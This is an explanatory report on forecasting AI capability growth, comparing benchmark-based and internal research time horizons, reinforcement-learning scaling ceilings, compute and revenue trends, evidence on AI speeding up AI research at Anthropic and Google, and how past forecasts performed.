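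People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In interviews, researchers there criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. This is early evidence that agents can also contribute to the less well-defined parts of research.

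Google's safety report for its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, though people remain involved. Google's internal 80 percent horizon was about 9 minutes, according to ratios the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated from the company's data.

### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal horizons with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. Naam derives the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons at 80 percent success. One version of the comparison pairs each company's internal result with the benchmark estimate for the same model. Another uses the best models available on September 1, 2026, and a third takes its horizons from the *AI 2027* scenario.

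| Source of the 80 percent horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index score, matched models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index score, best models on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The estimate in the last row is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough calculation above. If the first row uses the same internal horizons, the matched estimates are between six and seven hours.

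Naam concludes that benchmark extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. Naam mainly attributes this to benchmarks favoring tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data on AI's performance in real research when they made their models.

Using an 80 percent success threshold makes the gap look larger. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week means 40 hours at 50 percent success, that horizon is about 18 times OpenAI's internal figure of 133 minutes.

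A constant gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work would only push back the forecast dates. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. If the gap keeps widening, the delay grows and the benchmark trend becomes a poor guide to the rate of progress as well. In OpenAI's data, progress was fairly fast at 50 percent success and slow at 80 percent, which suggests that whether the gap widens depends on how reliable the work has to be.

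### Three objections

Naam responds to critics who question the choice of index, suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, or point to impossible tasks in the internal data.

The index measures time horizons only indirectly, and its estimates are shaky for the newest models. But by Ho and colleagues' formula, a 33-fold error would require misjudging a model's ability by 0.95 units, nearly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Errors in human completion times are also too small to explain the gap by themselves. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The matched estimates are therefore fairly credible, while the 26.7-hour figure relies more on extrapolation.

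Anthropic's possible lead doesn't affect the matched comparison, because OpenAI's and Google's models are on both sides of it. The lead could explain part of the roughly fourfold difference between the first and last rows of the table. Outsiders have little evidence about how well Anthropic's models do in the company's own work. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't a success rate. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

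METR had much more access, but it reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam calls this secrecy irresponsible. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), Grendel1209 doubts that Anthropic's lead is large enough to matter much, since GPT-6.2 isn't far behind Opus 5.5. OpenAI's researchers had greatly increased their use of agents, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off.

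The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR bases most of its task lengths on people who succeeded, so somebody has shown that those tasks can be done. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an idea work that never will. Take the earlier example of a model with a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes, and suppose that a fixed share of tasks of every length is impossible:

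| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50 percent horizon | Measured 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 10% | 221 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 15% | 177 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 137 minutes | None |

If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, the 80 percent horizon falls to a tenth of its true value, while the 50 percent horizon falls by less than half. If 20 percent are impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80 percent horizon, because its success rate could never exceed 80 percent. Impossible or hopelessly vague requests could account for much of Naam's ratio and for the slow growth of OpenAI's 80 percent horizon, but persistent careless errors by the agents would produce the same pattern. A company could distinguish between the two explanations by having skilled people attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed.

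### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI solved open mathematical problems that mathematicians had chosen for their importance, not to test AI. These results show that AI's success on verifiable tasks extends beyond benchmarks, and that benchmark trends in mathematics did point to an ability that matters outside the tests.

These problems still have much in common with test questions. People had already decided which problems were worth solving and stated them precisely, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The results provide little evidence about whether AI can choose a good problem or work with half-stated goals. They also don't show how much other work people can turn into tasks with a clear goal and a reliable check.

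Checking a model's results takes effort even in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

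## When the sources of progress change

Until about 2024, most of the gains in AI capabilities came from pretraining. Since then, developers have also relied on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer and, most recently, AI that helps with AI research. Gains from all these sources can form a single straight line on a graph of time horizons. Anyone who extends that line assumes either that the latest source will keep producing gains or that another will replace it when it stops.

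### Text for pretraining

Larger pretraining runs need more text as well as more chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year and that good text written by people was becoming scarce.

DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough idea of when that text might run out. Training takes $C = 6ND$ operations, so with $D = 20N$ the amount of text is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}.$$

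A pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the total used to train Grok 4, would use about 41 trillion tokens. In 2024 Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, enough for a run roughly 50 times as large. If runs grow fivefold a year, they will reach that size in about two and a half years. The date is very uncertain, because a stock three times as large would allow nine times the compute, and developers can repeat text or train on video.

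Epoch AI expects developers to get past the shortage of human text by using data that models produce, such as their successful attempts at problems. This works best where software can check the answer, so the shortage might slow other abilities while mathematics and programming keep improving.

### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. That month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an early believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

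OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the announcement, OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (high-school mathematics competition) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

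GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o, so pretraining hadn't stopped working. But a far cheaper model with more reinforcement learning beat GPT-4.5 on both tests. Neither the news reports nor these scores show that loss had deviated from its predicted curve. That curve falls slowly. By DeepMind's formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by only 0.05 to 0.07.

OpenAI's next gains came from sources other than larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' index of model ability, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed that rise.

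Scale seems to have helped again in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos exceeded the earlier trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought the jump might reflect a one-off increase in training compute and that it was too early to call it an acceleration.

### A ceiling for reinforcement learning

Developers started with very little reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement learning used only 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025). OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Khatri and colleagues tested whether the early part of a reinforcement learning run could be used to predict the rest, in experiments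 that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip).

In most of the experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practiced on about 53,000 math problems. Software checked each final answer. The researchers kept 1,000 problems aside and regularly measured the model's pass rate on them, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

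where $R$ is the pass rate, $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With an invented start of 30 percent, ceiling of 65 percent, midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and $B = 1.7$, the curve gives:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
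|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 33.0% | |
| 5,000 | 38.2% | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 47.5% | 9.3 |
| 20,000 | 56.8% | 9.3 |
| 40,000 | 62.0% | 5.2 |
| 80,000 | 64.0% | 2.0 |
| 160,000 | 64.7% | 0.7 |

For the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The fit predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the pass rate leveled off near 65 percent. In a similar test on a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000.

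A power law can have a ceiling too. Khatri and colleagues tried $R = A - D/C^{B}$, with $D$ a constant, which nearly matches the S-shaped curve well above the midpoint. Early on, returns increase on the S-shaped curve but shrink on the power law. Fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100 percent, which would mean that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out more of the early data lowered that ceiling to 74 percent but did not change the S-shaped curve's estimate. The researchers had searched only for S-curve ceilings between 45 and 80 percent, so the S-curve fit could not have returned 100 percent, but its best value was well inside that range.

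Developers' choices affect the ceiling in reinforcement learning much more than they affect the irreducible loss in pretraining. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger pretrained model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one, and overtook it using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Progress in reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on progress in pretraining. Some recipes that led at small budgets had lower ceilings and fell behind at larger ones, which is consistent with Sutton's lesson.

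These forecasts reach only two or three times beyond the data, and they continue a run already under way. Marin's loss forecast extrapolated by a factor of 300, to a model that nobody had yet trained. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also raises doubt about whether most developers would see the ceiling. It compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fit the data with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau usually appears only late in training. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, and less reliable for coding and planning.

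In the invented example, the pass rate rises by 9.3 points per doubling between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, so the trend looks like a straight line. A forecaster who extended that line to 160,000 GPU-hours would predict a pass rate of about 85 percent, which is 20 points too high.

### A one-time gain?

One argument that the fast progress since 2024 can't last is based on reinforcement learning's small starting share of training compute. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 3.75. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total by only a third, from 103.75 to 137.5. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total almost three and a half times, to 475. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total itself.

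On this view, progress should return to its old rate in 2026 or 2027, though models would keep their gains. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about 11 times as long as the old trend implied. They would then stay about two years ahead of that trend.

The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. This is evidence against the argument's timing but weaker evidence against its mechanism, because another source of progress may have replaced reinforcement learning just as its easy growth ended.

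### Longer reasoning before an answer

Models can also improve by using more compute on each answer. When Khatri and colleagues' smaller model reasons for its full allowance of 12,288 tokens, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is tiny compared with the compute used in training, but it recurs with every answer.

Epoch AI notes that earlier systems could already work longer on a problem, and that reinforcement learning made the extra work far more effective. Allowing longer responses can also improve the results of reinforcement learning. When Khatri and colleagues raised the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, training progressed more slowly at first but reached a higher pass rate.

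The trend in the best available scores reflects both better models and more spending per task. If spending per task rose tenfold a year, a task that costs 10 cents today would cost $1,000 in four years, and hiring a person might then be cheaper. Increased spending can keep raising scores only while the cost per task is small compared with the value of the work, or while better models and chips bring that cost down.

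### Methods that pay off at scale

Sevilla estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. This progress may depend partly on more chips, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. In Davidson's made-up numbers, the design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

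If companies keep enlarging their training runs, some of the gain from extra compute will look like progress in methods. Davidson supposes that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. The company can remove the effect of scale by testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the result matches what the old methods would have achieved with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that budget. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the apparent progress came from the larger run.

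This matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed. Davidson describes such models in terms of

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, better AI speeds up research more than enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, progress eventually slows down. Removing a quarter of the measured growth in efficiency would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.9, changing the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

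Davidson expects the real correction to be small because he guesses that companies measure their methods every few months, so compute has little time to grow between measurements. The correction would be much larger for a method discovered years before the runs that showed its value. Only the companies have the data to settle this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

Scale-dependent methods also make a slowdown in compute more serious. Under the earlier estimate, time horizons would still double every seven or eight months without any growth in compute, but this assumed that methods would improve as fast as before. If many methods need larger runs to be useful, progress would be slower than the estimate.

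### Chips and the money to buy them

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In November, it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents on all the chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. It expects that pace to slow.

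Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only for a while. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest runs at the time, and would need hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of power. A 1,000-fold increase takes four to five years if compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as it has in the past, but seven and a half years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI thought that exponential growth could continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gave for a departure from the trend were a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

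Revenue pays for part of this growth, but the combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even if no single company speeds up. In Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

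Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it made up most of the total. According to Fortune's report on its securities filing, the company grew about 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 4.7-fold a year.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Limits on text, chips and reinforcement learning would all slow the growth of AI capabilities, while AI that does AI research could speed it up. A straight line fitted to past results can't account for that speedup because the effect has only just begun.

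The best outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

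METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
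| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration isn't real.

The main estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone would fit a different explanation, in which Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

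Whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3 makes an enormous difference to a forecast. At the earlier pace of 0.55 index units a year, Ho and colleagues' formula multiplies the time horizon by about 8 in a year. The factor rises to 14 at 1.3 times that pace, 58 at twice that pace, and more than 400 at three times. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows only tenfold in a year. Either the formula no longer holds for the newest models, or the frontier as a whole hasn't sped up as much as Anthropic's internal index has.

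METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even those with full access couldn't settle the matter.

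### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute contributed a share $s$ of past progress and keeps growing as before, then better methods have to arrive

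$$m = \frac{2 - s}{1 - s}$$

times as fast to double the total. A share of one third gives 2.5 and a share of one half gives 3, the range that Cotra considers reasonable. Ho and colleagues' rough split, in which compute contributed 0.27 of 0.57 units a year, gives 2.9.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress is proportional to the square root of each. To make progress $m$ times as fast without extra compute, researchers have to work $m^2$ times as fast. Cotra takes $m$ to be 2 to 3, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, so the required factor is 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up good ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

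The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation involves several free choices and people judge their own speed poorly. Output figures can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the researcher would finish the same work only 1.8 times as fast.

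Cotra's larger concern is that the effect could compound, with better models speeding up the work on their successors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its dates earlier the same month. Such extrapolations assume that a change of pace measured at one company over about a year will keep growing.

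### A different result at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

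A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models.

The report and the remark can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace, and AI may now supply the extra effort. AI would then be a major factor in Google's progress without speeding it up, and progress would slow if AI's contribution stopped growing. The pace may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But the October report describes measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining his own company's success in an interview, so the report is better evidence about whether progress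 at Google had accelerated.

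## How past forecasts have fared

Since 2021, forecasters have made enough AI predictions with specific dates to check their accuracy. Most forecasts of test scores were too low, while some about coding agents in 2025 were too high. People who corrected for one error sometimes erred in the opposite direction.

### The MATH and MMLU contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. The forecasters could use any method, such as extending trends or combining other experts' views. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

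Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9 percent. Forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 68 percent. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Video action recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast, while image classifiers' resistance to deliberately misleading inputs improved somewhat more slowly.

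The forecasters had predicted a top MATH score of 12.7 percent for 2022 and had not expected scores to pass 50 percent until 2025, which Steinhardt had already found surprisingly fast. The actual 2022 result was 50.3 percent, from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. The miss was so large in good part because Google released Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. The best earlier score was about 7 percent, so a day earlier the forecast for 2022 would have been too high.

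Carelessness doesn't explain the miss, since forecasters with a strong record also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had also paid one such group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50 percent. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, but Eli Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit.

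Forecasters did better the next year. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH score reached 69.6 percent by June 2023, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, and the MMLU score was slightly above his median. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated what each would add. He got most of them right but forgot that larger models would also be trained on more data. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well as Steinhardt, but Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no probability to the MMLU result.

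Steinhardt also ranked the AI experts in a separate tournament above its superforecasters, who had excellent records on general questions. His evidence was indirect because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so he had to compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a fixed procedure instead of a panel. In February 2025 they predicted scores for January 2026 as follows:

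1. Take the models that were the best available when they came out, and draw a straight line through their Elo ratings over time. These ratings come from a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts Elo ratings into scores on a benchmark.
3. Extend the line to January 2026 and convert the rating into a score.

On older data, this procedure had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Some of those tests covered only two months, so they gave little indication of how accurate the procedure would be over a year.

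An agent's score also depends on the software that lets the model use tools. With the simple version used by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, while the best public version raised this to 62 percent. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents and the best ones.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people who had predicted the same scores for the end of 2025. Most of the respondents with AI experience were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

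| Benchmark | Extrapolation, simple agents | Extrapolation, best agents | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; experts score 1) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

For the best agents, the extrapolation and the survey were both 6 or 7 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. The survey was far more accurate on RE-Bench, but the extrapolation there assumed that little effort would go into getting the most out of each model, and the final score covered only five of the seven tasks.

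Pimpale and colleagues forecast that RE-Bench scores would reach the expert level around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached it about a year early. That was within the interval, but an interval of nearly eight years is a weak test of the forecast. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because almost all their data came from models made before reinforcement learning and long reasoning became important.

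Survey respondents also did well on FrontierMath, with a median forecast of 40 percent against a result of 40.7 percent. This was partly luck, because forecasts that were too low offset others that were too high. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored far above the previous best of 2 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards.

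The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The forecasters' 80 percent intervals contained the result 87 percent of the time on SWE-Bench Verified, but only 58 percent of the time on revenue.

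### Picking the wrong trend

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thought time horizons might grow even faster than the recent, faster trend. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and that a 50 percent horizon of eight hours by August had seemed plausible. GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours, 1.8 doublings short. The first model past eight hours came out about six months later.

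Greenblatt responded by lowering his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 percent. He also expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years, but progress was faster. Ajeya Cotra made a similar error in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for the faster recent trend, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra revised the guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

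The table shows how these forecasts score against the horizon Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, which was about 40 hours, or one working week.

| Forecast made | Method | Predicted 50 percent horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Expected jump from more reinforcement learning | 8 hours by August 2025 (plausible, not a median) | About 2¼ hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | GPT-5's horizon, doubling every 170 days | 15 to 23 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
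| Cotra, January 2026 | Long-run trend, adjusted upward | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Judgment after Claude Opus 4.6 | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |

(The range in the second row comes from METR's two measurements of GPT-5.)

The last two rows are provisional, because METR changed its tasks during the year and the new ones may be harder for AI at a given length. If those rows are right, Cotra's first forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the revision was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. Extending the middle of METR's three trends for a year from Claude Opus 4.5 gave 37 hours, closer than any of the four forecasts. But the other two trends gave 19 and 92 hours, and nobody knew in advance which of the three to use.

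Todd's early forecasts, described in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. Choosing the midpoint is sensible when two trends are equally likely, but it leads to errors in the same direction on every question that depends on them.

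### Misreading an S-shaped score

In August 2025 Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters on the panel, partly blames the error on a misunderstanding of how scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, even though it looks tiny.

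On an S-shaped curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, by a constant factor. Raising accuracy from 2 to 4 percent multiplies the odds by 2.0, and raising it from 10 to 20 percent multiplies them by 2.3, while raising it from 10 to 12 percent multiplies them by only 1.2.

A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have used the previous year's progress to predict the score for September 2026. The best score at the end of 2024 was 2 percent, or about 24 percent counting OpenAI's own figure for o3.

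| Score at the end of 2024 | Score at the end of 2025 | September 2026, adding the same points per month | September 2026, multiplying the odds by the same factor per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 69% | 90% |
| 24% | 40% | 52% | 54% |

Using the odds brings the forecast in the first row close to the actual 94 percent. It makes almost no difference in the second row, because the forecaster started from a point that makes progress look slow. Using the odds therefore helps only if the forecaster has also picked the right trend.

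The S-curve can also mislead optimists. Some people in the 2025 survey argued that SWE-Bench scores would rise quickly because the scores had entered the steep part of the curve. But the starting score was about 72 percent, where the curve has already begun to flatten, and errors in the test may keep even a perfect model below 100 percent.

### Events that no trend contained

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had settled dozens of open problems by December 2026, including the Riemann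 hypothesis.

Other forecasters were closer but still far too slow:

- The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a group of 339 people from industry, universities and policy, gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.
- On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. Their question was stricter, since the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof.
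- Todd gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

Todd knows of few people who foresaw the result. One was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

Forecasters had a trend in scores on hard problems with known answers, but no data on how those scores relate to solving problems that nobody has solved, because AI had solved almost none of them. Even someone who had predicted FrontierMath scores perfectly would have had to guess the size of the gap between the two abilities. Todd expected a larger gap than there turned out to be.

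Dates from large surveys are also less reliable than they look. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when AI would reach human level. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that asking about the full automation of labor instead moved the median by more than 69 years. The two questions differ somewhat in meaning, but not nearly enough to justify that gap. Most respondents probably had not worked out a forecast and came up with a date on the spot.

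### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding and then AI research in 2027. The AI Futures Project based it partly on trends in compute and time horizons, and partly on judgment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was the most likely single year for these events rather than the median, so the scenario was meant to be somewhat faster than the median forecast.

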